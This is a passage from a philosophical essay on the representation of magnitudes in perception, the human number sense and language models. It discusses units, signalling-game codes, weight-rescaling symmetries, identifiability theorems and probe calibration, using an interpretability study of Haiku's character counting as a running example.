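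Peacocke explains this by pointing out that the magnitudes that cause our perceptions have no units. If perception represents them as they are, it need not add any. This can't be the full explanation, because the temperature of the air has no unit either, yet a thermometer gives it in degrees because people have related its scale to a standard. So the argument depends on whether anything in perception serves as a standard.

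The quantities that language models read usually come with a unit. A model that represented duration independently of the unit would have to treat "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" alike, but Cacioli's comparison of whole states gave no sign of this.

### Measuring the world against the body

Peacocke mentions an objection by the philosophers Brad Thompson and David Chalmers, who deny that we perceive magnitudes. If your body and everything around you doubled in size overnight, everything would presumably look the same to you, although every length had changed.

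*Measuring up the World in Size and Distance Perception* (Bennett 2022) starts from a similar puzzle. In the film *Honey, I Shrunk the Kids*, a family dog looks enormous to the shrunken children. The dog is still about two feet high, but the children's experience isn't an illusion, because the dog really has become a threat. Bennett's explanation is that we perceive sizes relative to our own bodies, and the dog is now many times as high as the children's eyes.

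On flat ground, the geometry of vision makes this easy. The horizon is always at eye level, so if it crosses a tree halfway up, the tree is twice as high as the viewer's eyes. Distance requires only the angle *A* at which the viewer looks down to the foot of the object. If *h* is the height of the eyes and *d* the distance along the ground, then

$$\frac{d}{h} = \frac{1}{\tan A}.$$

An object 45° below the horizon is one eye height away, and one about 27° below is two eye heights away. Bennett cites experiments in which people seem to use this kind of information.

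A child and an adult will therefore see the same tree as different numbers of eye heights tall, and both will be right. They can still agree that a fire hydrant is half as high as a car, because that ratio doesn't depend on the viewer. Bennett's account also explains why the world would look the same if everything in it, including our bodies, doubled in size. On that account, we perceive ratios between objects and our bodies, and the doubling leaves those ratios unchanged.

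Bennett distinguishes perceiving an object's height relative to a body from measuring it in body units. If I can see from the horizon that a tree is twice as high as my eyes, I have a ratio, and I don't have to assign the number 1 to anything. Eye height therefore doesn't have to be a unit of perception.

Bennett suspects that units play some part mainly because of how the brain combines evidence. When people look at a tennis ball while holding it, their judgement of its width appears to be an average of the estimates from vision and touch, with more weight on the less variable one. Suppose vision puts the ball at 3 eye widths and touch puts it at 0.7 palm widths. The average of 3 and 0.7 is meaningless. But if the palm is four eyes wide, the estimate from touch becomes 2.8 eye widths, and an equally weighted average is 2.9 eye widths. Bennett concludes that averaging requires a shared unit,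 though he allows that the unit may belong only to the computation and not to the experience.

This is a problem for the idea that perception uses only ratios to different parts of the body. It is less of a problem for Peacocke, because we can average two lengths without naming a unit, by joining them end to end and taking half. The brain's computation may need a common scale, but its result doesn't depend on which one. In palm widths, the two estimates are 0.75 and 0.7, and their average is 0.725, which is again 2.9 eye widths.

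Measurement theory also limits what can serve as a unit. The psychologist Dennis Proffitt has proposed that people perceive distances partly in terms of the energy they would need to walk them. Bennett objects that choosing a unit of length means choosing a length and assigning it the number 1. Calories may influence how far away something looks, but they can't be a unit of distance. By the same rule, if Haiku's state represents the width of a line, a character can be the unit only where all characters have the same width, as in a monospaced font. A token could not be the unit, because tokens vary in width.

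### What the number sense represents

People and many other animals can see that one group has more members than another without counting. Psychologists attribute this ability to an *approximate number system*, or "number sense". Like the perception of length, it follows Weber's Law, so its accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers.

In *The number sense represents (rational) numbers* (2021), Sam Clarke and Jacob Beck defend the view that the number sense really represents numbers. These include whole numbers such as 7 and fractions such as 3.5, but not irrational numbers such as √2.

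Critics suspect the system responds to something else that varies with number, such as the total area of the dots. Ball, in the commentary *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*, thinks Clarke and Beck have answered this doubt. People can compare a number of dots with a number of tones, and tones have no area. The system is also sensitive to how a scene divides into items. When thin lines connect dots into dumbbells, people see fewer items, although the total area hardly changes.

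Ball is less convinced by the claim about fractions. In one experiment, infants chose between two jars of lollipops and tended to pick the jar more likely to yield their favourite flavour. Ball argues that they only had to compare ratios to do this. Fractions are numbers and can be added, but Ball thinks it makes no sense to add ratios such as 1:2 and 3:4.

On Scott's theory, we can add ratios by writing them with the same second term and adding the first terms, so 1:2 plus 3:4 is 2:4 plus 3:4, or 5:4. Combining two jars gives a different result. If one of the two lollipops in one jar is cherry, and three of the four in another are, the combined jar has four cherry lollipops out of six, which is two-thirds rather than five-quarters. So Ball is right that choosing between jars doesn't show that infants can add fractions, even if ratios do have sums.

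Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, argue that the approximate number system represents *pure magnitudes* rather than numbers of any kind, an idea that also goes back to Eudoxus. A pure magnitude is an amount that we can order, add and compare by ratio, but it isn't an amount of anything in particular, such as length or time. Gross and colleagues claim that this explains the evidence more simply.

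### The argument from units

The two views seem to differ about units. If the system represents the number of dots, one dot has to count as one, but any amount of a pure magnitude could serve as the unit. So we might try to decide between the views by looking for a fixed unit.

Suppose an animal sees five pieces of fruit go behind a screen, then three more, and has to choose between the hidden fruit and a visible pile of seven. It should prefer the hidden fruit because 5 + 3 is greater than 7. As with Haiku's line-breaking rule, multiplying every number by the same positive constant doesn't affect the choice. The ratio of 8 to 7 also stays the same, so Weber's Law predicts the same difficulty. No task that involves only comparing, adding and subtracting can reveal a unit.

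This favours pure magnitudes if we should attribute only as much content as the behaviour requires. But a farmer who counted eggs and then only compared the totals wouldn't need a unit for that comparison either, and the farmer's numbers clearly have one. So the lack of evidence for a unit is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Comparisons between sight and hearing look more promising for Clarke and Beck. Seven dots match 7 tones in number, but there is no fact about whether a 7-centimetre line matches a 7-second tone, because those numbers depend on the units. If people and animals can match dots to tones without learning a conversion rate, something must already link the two senses. The obvious candidate is that one dot and one tone each count as one.

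Defenders of pure magnitudes can reply that each item adds the same amount, whether the animal sees it or hears it. This explains the match without making that amount the number 1. The two views then differ only in whether the amount for a single item has a special status.

Multiplication could reveal such a status. A person who represents 3 rows and 4 dots per row, and multiplies the two, should get 12. If we double the number assigned to each amount, 3, 4 and 12 become 6, 8 and 24, but 6 times 8 is 48. So multiplying two represented numbers requires a particular unit, whereas doubling a collection does not. Peacocke's point about Newton's law applies here, since we can multiply numbers or ratios but not two magnitudes. Ball suggests two other signs that a system represents numbers as numbers, namely sensitivity to whether the members of two collections pair off exactly and sensitivity to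 which number comes next.

Asking people to estimate the number of dots would be less informative, because someone who says "about thirty" has learned to connect internal states with number words. They could have learned this no matter what amount stood for a single dot.

The argument from units does not help with fractions either. If the amounts for 7 dots and 2 dots are 7*λ* and 2*λ*, their ratio is 3.5 for any *λ*. Pure magnitudes therefore provide the ratio that Clarke and Beck describe as a rational number, without a unit for either collection.

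The claim that the system represents fractions but not irrational numbers faces a different difficulty. Any two collections have a common measure, because a single item fits a whole number of times into both, so fractions can describe every ratio between them. By Bennett and Miller's result, real numbers can too. So no experiment with collections could give the system an irrational ratio to represent. Experimenters could use the side and diagonal of a square, but an approximate system could hardly distinguish √2 from 1.41. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that the system represents a continuous magnitude.

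Ball also argues that imprecision in a value can be part of what a state represents, not only a fault in how the state represents it. A system might represent a collection as having eight members or as having roughly eight. If the collection has nine, only the second representation is correct. Probes of Haiku's state had a typical error of about five characters, which might mean that the state represents 42 characters imprecisely or that it represents roughly 42.

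Ball also describes a position between numbers and pure magnitudes. A system might represent the number of items in a collection without representing it as something that comes in whole steps. This would be plausible if the system only compared, added and subtracted sizes, since those operations also work on continuous magnitudes. Haiku seems to fit this description. It adds up token lengths and compares the total with a width, and it could do the same with lengths in centimetres. Its state could therefore be about the number of characters even if nothing in the network treats that number as a whole number.

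## Codes that can change while behaviour stays the same

A new code between a sender and a receiver changes the signals themselves, which a new unit does not. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described the choice of a code with a simple game that also fits the layers of a neural network quite well.

### Two codes for one game

Suppose one person can see whether a water tank is low or full, and can light either a red lamp or a blue one. A second person sees only the lamps and decides whether to run the pump. The tank is low half the time. Both gain a point if the pump runs when the tank is low or stays off when it is full.

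Each person has four possible rules. The sender can light red for low and blue for full, do the reverse, always light red or always light blue. Of the 16 ways to combine a sender's rule with a receiver's, two always succeed, two always fail and the other 12 succeed half the time. Red goes with a low tank in one successful pair and with a full tank in the other. If only one person switches from one code to the other, the pump always does the wrong thing, but if both switch, it works as well as before. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, call each successful pair a strict Nash equilibrium, because anyone who changes their rule alone does worse.

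Lewis assumed that the two people choose their rules rationally. The *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* points out that this limited the model's appeal as an explanation of meaning, since rational agents already have thoughts about things. Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple forms of learning. He reports that in the simplest games, almost every starting point then leads to one of the successful codes.

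The choice of red for low tanks is arbitrary, but once both people follow a code, what a lamp indicates is no longer up to them. Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content that a signal can then have. Its *informational content* is the probability of each state, given the signal. Suppose a wiring fault lights the red lamp for one in ten full tanks. When the red lamp is on, the probability is then about 0.91 that the tank is low and about 0.09 that it is full. These figures would be the same even if the receiver always did the wrong thing.

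A signal's *functional content* includes only the states that help to keep the code in use, which are those where both people do better than they would without signals. They gain nothing from running the pump when the tank is full, so the red lamp's functional content is that the tank is low. The lamp is therefore wrong when the fault lights it. If the two people swap the colours, both kinds of content move from red to blue.

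In a neural network, an earlier layer acts as the sender and a later one as the receiver. Gradient descent adjusts both to reduce the same error, so their training objectives never conflict. In a transformer, however, many layers read the same residual stream, and a new code works only if all of them change together.

### Rescaling and rotating a network

The smallest network with a code has one weight on each side. The first layer multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w* and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The second layer multiplies the resulting activation *h* by a weight *v*:

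$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx), \qquad y = vh.$$

With *w* = 2, *v* = 3 and *x* = 5, the activation is 10 and the output is 30. If we multiply *w* by 10 and divide *v* by 10, the activation is 100 but the output is still 30. The same holds for every input and any positive factor. If we multiplied only *w* by 10, the output would be 300, just as the pump fails when only one person changes codes.

An activation of 100 in one network needn't stand for more than an activation of 10 in another. Both activations are responses to an input of 5, carry the same information and lead to the same output, so a tracking account and a functional account would each give them the same content. Within each network, doubling a positive input still doubles the activation. The activations can therefore be multiplied by any positive constant, like measurements on a ratio scale, but this is a fact about the vehicle rather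 than what it represents.

How a code can be rescaled without changing behaviour depends on what each component computes. A ReLU unit can't be rescaled by a negative factor, because ReLU would turn the activation into 0. Smoother functions such as GELU don't allow exact rescaling. In an attention head, we can multiply every query by 10 and divide every key by 10 without changing their dot products.

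The residual stream also allows rotations. In the invented network from the introduction, the probe *T* = 4*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 2 gave the temperature in a weather report. Let us turn every vector by 90°, so that the new activations are *g*₁ = −*h*₂ and *g*₂ = *h*₁. The probe becomes

$$T = -2g_1 + 4g_2 + 2.$$

The vector for 20 °C has changed from (3, 3) to (−3, 3), but the new probe still gives 6 + 12 + 2 = 20. To rotate a transformer's residual stream, we rotate everything the layers write to it and adjust every matrix that reads from it. All the activations may change, but the distances and angles between activation vectors do not, so Haiku's curve for the character count would keep its shape.

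Most transformers normalise the vector in the stream before each layer multiplies it by a matrix. Without that step, we could also stretch some directions and shrink others. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its components. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, so we can still rotate the stream once we have merged the layer's learned multipliers into the next matrix. An uneven stretch changes the root mean square by different factors for different vectors, so the next layer can't simply compensate with a new matrix.

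Another method, layer normalisation, first subtracts the average of the components. This singles out one direction, which a rotation must leave in place to keep behaviour the same. Both methods also allow a change of scale. If we multiply everything in the stream by 10, the normalisation removes the factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

### How training narrows the choice

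Codes that give the same output may still differ in how heavily training penalises them or in how fragile they are. Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the small network, this sum is 4 + 9 = 13 for the first pair of weights and about 400 for the rescaled pair. The smallest sum that preserves the output is 12, when both weights are √6, and the activation for an input of 5 is then about 12.2. If training instead penalised the sum of the squared activation and the squared second weight, the activation with the lowest penalty for this input would be about 5.5. So the size of the activation partly reflects what training penalises.

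Noise can have a similar effect. Suppose that small, independent random errors with variance *σ*² affect both weights. The variance of the output is then approximately

$$x^2\sigma^2(w^2 + v^2),$$

which is about 31 times as large for the rescaled weights as for the original ones. Noise in the input behaves differently. It reaches the output multiplied by *wv*, which is 6 in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either code.

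Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove much more general results for two-layer linear networks. Among all networks that solve a task perfectly, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same hidden states up to a rotation or reflection. Robustness to errors in the weights also restricts the hidden states, but robustness to input noise doesn't. Simulations suggest that the same principles hold in non-linear networks.

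Without such restrictions, the hidden states can take almost any arrangement. In one example from Braun and colleagues, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They choose weights that arrange the items' hidden states in the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly. The distances between the states then don't reflect the hierarchy. A structural account has to explain why the elephant isn't part of the content. Williams's condition helps, because the network's success doesn't depend on a match between the items and an elephant.

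Weight decay penalises rotated codes equally, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. But the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may affect them differently. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves the weights along that line, whichever axes we use to describe them. Adam, a popular optimiser for language models, adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, so its first step changes both weights by the same amount. If we had rotated the axes so that the gradient was (5, 0), Adam would have moved along the gradient's line. Two networks that differ only by a rotation therefore give the same outputs but can develop differently in further training.

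### When equally good models must agree

In all these examples, we changed the code and kept the output fixed. Identifiability theorems instead assume that two models give the same outputs and establish how different their internal states can be.

The best-known result for language models comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It applies to models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which turn an input *x* into a final vector **f**(*x*) and have a vector **g**(*y*) for each possible next token *y*. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of these two vectors. For any two tokens *a* and *b*,

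$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\big(\mathbf{g}(a) - \mathbf{g}(b)\big).$$

If another model always gives the same probabilities, its final vectors must satisfy the same equations with its own token vectors. Suppose the final vector has *M* dimensions. With *M* pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, we can solve for one model's final vector in terms of the other's. The solution is

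$$\mathbf{f}'(x) = A\,\mathbf{f}(x),$$

where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on the tokens the diversity condition. A model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions should easily meet it.

The theorem depends on the receiver's limits. In the tank game, the second person can pair any lamp with any action. With 150 lamps for 150 water levels, any one-to-one pairing would work, including one that scrambled the order. Because the last step of a language model can only take dot products, far fewer codes will work there.

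Lee and Kondor (2026) add in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that the final vectors may also differ by a fixed shift if the last step includes a constant for each token. The two models' states are then related by an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. For a single number, that is the same freedom as on an interval scale. Affine maps preserve midpoints, so if the state for 20 lies halfway between those for 10 and 30 in one model, it does in the other too.

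Lee and Kondor use this result to decide which kinds of probe make sense. An affine map turns any linear probe into another linear probe with the same output for every input. This isn't guaranteed for a probe limited to a few individual activations, which could succeed on one model and fail on an equivalent one. An affine map can also change distances and principal components. Two models related only by an affine map could therefore differ on the spacing measures of Cacioli and of AlQuabeh and colleagues, even though they always give the same answers.

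Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and near agreement is much less informative about their representations than exact agreement would be. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map brings their final vectors close together. KL divergence measures the difference between probability distributions and is closely related to the usual training loss.

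To construct such a pair, they start with a model whose final vectors form one cluster for each label. They then rearrange the clusters, along with the labels' own vectors, so that the labels have different neighbours. The most probable label for each input stays the same, and only the less probable ones change. If the model gives the top label a probability close to 1, those changes hardly affect the KL divergence. In practice, too, some image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on a standard dataset had similar accuracy but very different final vectors.

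Most of the same team found a better measure in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. There, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their final vectors must be nearly related by a linear map. A small KL divergence ensures close logits only if every label always has at least some minimum probability *τ*, and even then the squared distance between logits can be up to

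$$\frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}$$

times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, *τ* can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. For a language model, the guarantee is practically worthless.

All of these results concern the last vector before the output, whereas Haiku's character count appears in the first layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers. Their theorem requires that trained models agree in their outputs, and that the rest of the network roughly preserves distances between states. If it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the states of two trained models match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to

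$$\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

In the small ReLU network, *L* = 0 would require *v* = 1, so an output of 30 would need an activation of exactly 30. The guarantee weakens quickly as *L* grows, with the square root reaching 0.14 at *L* = 0.01 and 0.46 at *L* = 0.1.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although some common training methods push networks towards meeting it. It seems doubtful that Haiku's character count meets it. Deleting the count had little effect except where a newline came next, so even large differences in the count often barely change the next prediction.

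They also distinguish *statistical* identifiability, where every training run produces the same states up to a simple transformation, from *structural* identifiability, where the states match a particular variable behind the data. Only structural identifiability bears directly on content, and it needs further assumptions about where the data came from. If Anthropic trained Haiku ten times and got the same curve each time, we still wouldn't know whether the curve represented characters or columns.

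### Logarithmic and linear number lines

Psychologists face a similar problem with the "mental number line", the idea that the brain represents numbers by positions on an internal scale. As Beck pointed out, Weber's Law fits both a logarithmic scale with constant noise and a linear one with noise proportional to the number.

How easily someone can tell two numbers apart depends on the gap between their positions relative to the noise. For a larger number *m* and a smaller number *n*, this is

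$$\frac{\ln m - \ln n}{\sqrt{2}\,s} \quad\text{on the logarithmic theory and}\quad \frac{m - n}{k\sqrt{m^2 + n^2}} \quad\text{on the linear one.}$$

Here *s* is the constant noise and *k* is the noise as a fraction of the number. If we multiply both numbers by 10, neither expression changes, so comparing 100 with 120 is exactly as hard as comparing 10 with 12. With *s* and *k* both at 0.15, the logarithmic theory predicts that people will choose the larger number in either pair 80.5% of the time, and the linear theory predicts 80.3%. For 10 and 20, both predict more than 99.8%.

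Large samples of comparisons do little to distinguish the linear theory from the logarithmic one. Halberda (2016), in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*, describes a study in which more than 10,000 people judged which of two groups had more dots. Their accuracy declined smoothly as the ratio between the two numbers approached 1. Halberda explains this with the linear theory, but the logarithmic theory predicts nearly the same curve.

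The reason for the close match is that either code can be turned into something very like the other. Suppose the position for *n* is ln *n* plus a small error *ε*. If a later stage takes the exponential, it gets

$$e^{\ln n + \varepsilon} = n\,e^{\varepsilon} \approx n(1 + \varepsilon),$$

which is a linear code with noise proportional to *n*. The match isn't perfect, so the shape of the errors could separate the theories. On the logarithmic theory, an estimate of 80 for a group of 100 should be about as common as one of 125, since both are wrong by the same ratio. On the linear theory, it should be about as common as 120. But learned number words could distort such estimates.

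Tasks that involve subtraction look more promising, but they can reveal how an animal calculates without revealing how its brain stores numbers. The gap between 10 and 20 is the same as the gap between 100 and 110 on a linear scale, but about seven times as large on a logarithmic one. If an animal treats the two differences as equal, simply subtracting logarithmic positions can't explain its behaviour. But its brain could still store the numbers on a logarithmic scale and convert them to a linear one before subtracting.

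Direct recordings at least partly avoid this problem. Nieder and Miller reported in 2003 that neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex encode number on a compressed scale. To conclude that the number line itself is compressed, we would also have to know that downstream neurons respond to the property the researchers measured.

A neural network allows a cleaner test. Haiku's features cover wider ranges at higher counts, which could mean that the points for those counts lie closer together or that the states scatter more widely around them. Researchers can measure the spacing and the scatter separately. They could also add noise of a fixed size to the state, which should cause larger errors at higher counts if the points there lie closer together, but similar errors at every count if the points are evenly spaced.

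Even then, the answer would describe only one of several codes that might work. If later layers can undo a nonlinear change in the scale, another network could space the same counts differently and behave in the same way. The spacing at the final layer cannot vary like this under the conditions of Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because no affine map turns evenly spaced points on a line into logarithmically spaced ones. But a state with many dimensions can contain one direction for a number and another for its logarithm, so a code can be both linear and logarithmic.

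### What the strength of an activation stands for

The small network could have an activation of either 10 or 100 for the same input, so the strength of an activation means nothing by itself. It can stand for an amount when compared with other activations in the same network. In the small network, a stronger activation goes with a larger input and leads to a larger output. But an activation's strength could also stand for confidence, as when a forecaster says that rain is 90% likely, which doesn't mean that a lot of rain will fall.

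In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes that a representation is linear, in the sense that matters most, if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity. This definition also applies to curves, with each point on the curve becoming a ray from the origin. Moving along a ray changes the intensity, while moving from one ray to another changes what the vector represents. Olah leaves open whether more intensity means a larger amount or more confidence.

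One drawback of representing an amount by a vector's length is that zero becomes ambiguous. If length stood for the amount of rain, a report of no rain and a text that never mentioned the weather would both give a vector of length zero. A network could avoid this by adding a constant or by using a separate feature to mark that the text mentions rain. It could also represent amounts as points on a curve, where zero can have its own direction.

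In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues read the estimate from the nearest point on the curve and the model's confidence from the vector's length in the six dimensions that represent the count. An example with two features shows why both measurements are needed. Suppose one feature is most active at 45 characters and its neighbour at 55, and both are at half strength for a count of 50. The first feature would also be at half strength for a count of 40, so identifying the count requires the relative strengths of both features. If both fell to quarter strength, the estimate would still be 50, but the vector would be half as long.

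The geometry of a curve gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the evidence leaves two counts equally likely and the state is the average of their vectors, which both have length 1. The average has a length of about 0.87 if the vectors point 60° apart, but only 0.5 if they point 120° apart. More widely spread possibilities therefore produce a shorter vector. Haiku may not compute such an average, but its attention heads do add up several rough estimates, which would partly cancel out when they differed.

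Length also affects attention. Halving the length of a query vector halves its dot products with the keys. If one earlier token had a score of 4 and another had 0, the head would give the first about 55 times as much attention as the second. With the scores halved, it would give the first only about 7 times as much. A shorter count vector would therefore make a boundary head less selective, which is appropriate when the count is uncertain. Because of normalisation, this effect depends on the length of the count's part relative to the rest of the residual stream.

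The substitution experiment moved the state to different points on the curve, so it mainly tested the estimate. To test what length represents, researchers could shorten the count's part of the vector without changing its direction. Haiku should then rely less on the count if length represents confidence, or break the line as if the count were lower if length represents an amount.

Halberda draws a similar distinction for the human number sense. Seeing nine dots produces a hump of activity along the number line. Halberda argues that the hump's position gives an estimate of one exact number, and its width separately signals how uncertain that estimate is. Many psychologists instead take the width to show that the brain represents number only vaguely.

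Halberda supports this with a thought experiment. If you walk towards a distant wall with your eyes closed, you become less and less sure how far away it is. But you don't expect to sink gradually into the wall, because you still take yourself to be in one exact place. Halberda also points out that animals can distinguish numbers that some psychologists had thought indistinguishable. For example, a pigeon chose correctly between 45 and 50 about 70% of the time.

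These considerations show that someone can think of an exact value despite a wide hump, but not that the hump itself represents one. Your belief that you are in one exact place could come from a general understanding of solid objects. A pigeon whose states represented "roughly 45" and "roughly 50" could still do better than chance, since these contents differ too. So Ball's suggestion that imprecision can be part of the content remains open, both for the number sense and for Haiku.

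Confidence can vary while the estimate stays the same, which is Halberda's more useful point for neural networks. Fog makes you less certain of the distance to a wall even if your best guess is still ten feet. To test for something similar in Haiku, we could compare lines that all have 42 characters, some made of common words and others of strings whose lengths are hard to estimate. If the vectors for the harder lines were shorter and the estimates from them less accurate, vector length would track reliability. If Haiku also relied less on the shorter vectors, we would have good reason to say that vector length represents confidence.

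## The interpreter's part in naming a quantity

Before testing what a state represents, a researcher has to choose a quantity to look for and a way to assign numbers to it. Physicists studying heat had the same difficulty, which took them much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to deal with.

### How to check a thermometer

Suppose we mark three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. One contains mercury, one alcohol and one water. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives their readings in the same surroundings:

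| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, we would have to compare the readings with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust.

We can't observe a quantity *X* directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, *Y*, by a law *X* = *f*(*Y*). But testing the law requires values of *X*, which we get from the law itself. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Philosophers also call it the *coordination problem*, because a quantity in a theory has to be coordinated with a procedure for measuring it.

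In 1772, De Luc tried to solve the problem by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should produce a temperature halfway between the two, which on his scale was 40 degrees. In that mixture a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc decided mercury was best. But his calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton doubted this, and checking it would again require a reliable thermometer.

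### Stipulation, correction and modelling

One option is to pick a standard and define temperature by it. Mach argued in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature* that thermal states exist in nature but that the numbers assigned to them rest on three conventions. People chose to measure heat by changes in volume, chose a substance, and chose a rule for matching numbers to volumes. Until they had made these choices, there was no fact about whether mercury expands evenly.

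Even the rule for matching numbers can determine whether a scale has a lowest value. On the usual temperature scale, a gas loses 1/273 of the pressure it has at the melting point of ice with each degree of cooling, so its pressure would reach zero at −273 °C, or absolute zero. The same reasoning applied to the expansion of mercury would put absolute zero at −5000 °C. Dalton used a scale on which the temperature falls by ten degrees whenever the gas's pressure is divided by 1.0179. We can repeat that division forever without reaching zero, so Dalton's scale has no lowest temperature. Mach concluded that a limit in the numbers isn't evidence of a limit in nature. Physicists now have other reasons to believe in absolute zero, but Mach was right that the numbers alone can't establish it.

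The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that stipulation makes the choice of a standard look arbitrary and permanent. In practice, scientists choose standards partly on evidence and replace them with better ones.

Henri Victor Regnault found such evidence in the 1840s without knowing any true temperatures. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees.

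Chang sees this as one step in a long process of *epistemic iteration*. People began with sensations of hot and cold, then built instruments that could only rank objects by warmth, and later added numbers. Each new standard relied on the previous one and corrected it. Regnault's air thermometer depended on a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes, where mercury's errors made little difference.

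Air thermometers could all agree with one another even if air expands unevenly, so agreement does not prove that a scale is accurate. For very high temperatures, Josiah Wedgwood proposed a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrink in a kiln. His critics preferred other methods, whose results agreed with one another. According to NYU's slides, Chang considers each of these methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's and thinks their main strength was that they agreed.

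A more recent approach starts from a description of the instrument. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, distinguishes an instrument's *indication*, such as the height of a column, from a measurement *outcome*, which is a claim about the object. To infer the outcome, we need a calibration function that relates the indication to the quantity and to any outside influences. The function depends on what we assume about the instrument. Ryder's alcohol column at 3.5 centimetres means 10 °C if we assume the glass is intact, but 12 °C if we know that some alcohol has leaked out.

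### What a probe's labels decide

A probing experiment resembles calibrating a thermometer. The activations correspond to the instrument's raw readings, the probe to the function that converts readings into temperatures, and the researcher's labels to the reference standard. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher usually knows the true number in the text and is trying to find out what the model's state represents. The researcher has no independent record of what that state represents against which to check the labels.

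Suppose one internal coordinate has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 when a network reads the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. We train one linear probe to predict the logarithm (to base 10) and another to predict the number itself:

| Number in the text | Coordinate | Logarithm probe | Number probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −185 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 123 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 432 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 741 |
| R² | | 1.00 | 0.68 |

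The scores show that powers of ten are evenly spaced along this coordinate, which is not enough to conclude that the network represents logarithms. If the coordinate's values had been 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the two scores would have been swapped.

The scores also depend on which numbers we test. Over a narrow range, a logarithm is almost a straight line. With the numbers 100, 110, 120 and 130, the number probe would reach an R² of 0.998 on a logarithmic coordinate, and we would have little reason to mention logarithms.

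Mach gave a similar example. We can number musical tones by their rates of vibration or by the logarithms of those rates. The logarithms show the intervals more clearly, since every octave is then a step of the same size, but the tones are the same either way.

The difference in scores shows how easily the rest of the network can use the state. A later layer that can only take weighted sums could use the logarithm directly, but recovering the number would require further calculation. This leaves open whether the state represents the number or its logarithm.

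A probe can score well even on a quantity that nobody would attribute to the model. If linear probes can read a line's character count *c* and its width *k* from the same state, another linear probe can read any weighted sum of them, such as 3*c* − *k*. At the end of the aluminum prompt, this sum is 3 × 42 − 50 = 76. A probe for it would score very well, although the line-breaking rule doesn't use it.

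Gurnee and colleagues admit in a footnote that they began with the wrong labels. They first tried probes and interventions without looking at the attribution graph, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. In retrospect, they say they had trained probes for quantities other than those Haiku represents cleanly, giving as an example a fusion of the current token's position and the line width. They then used features for count and width to find better labels.

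This is much like Chang's process of correction, because a different method helped to improve a crude first measurement. But the features didn't come with names. The researchers had already chosen a quantity when they looked for the ten character-count features, because they found them by averaging each feature's activity at each count. They also chose to include the current token in the count. Leaving it out would have given the same states smaller numbers.

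### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorising labels, whatever the activations contain. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. The experimenter gives every word a random label, such as 7 for "cat" wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by learning them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Several of the number studies included similar controls, with random or shuffled numbers.

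We can apply the idea to the invented coordinate by shuffling the four labels. Averaged over all 24 orders, a linear probe has an R² of 0.33. Its R² is 0.67 higher than this average for the logarithm and 0.35 higher for the number. A probe that uses three independent activations instead of one has three weights and a constant, so it can fit any labels for four numbers perfectly. Its selectivity is therefore zero, and its perfect score is not evidence of what the activations represent.

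Control tasks are therefore a good defence against probes that are too powerful for their data, but they are less helpful in choosing between sensible labels. The number and its logarithm both beat random labels here because the coordinate rises with the number, and the number's square root would beat them for the same reason.

### Egan's gloss

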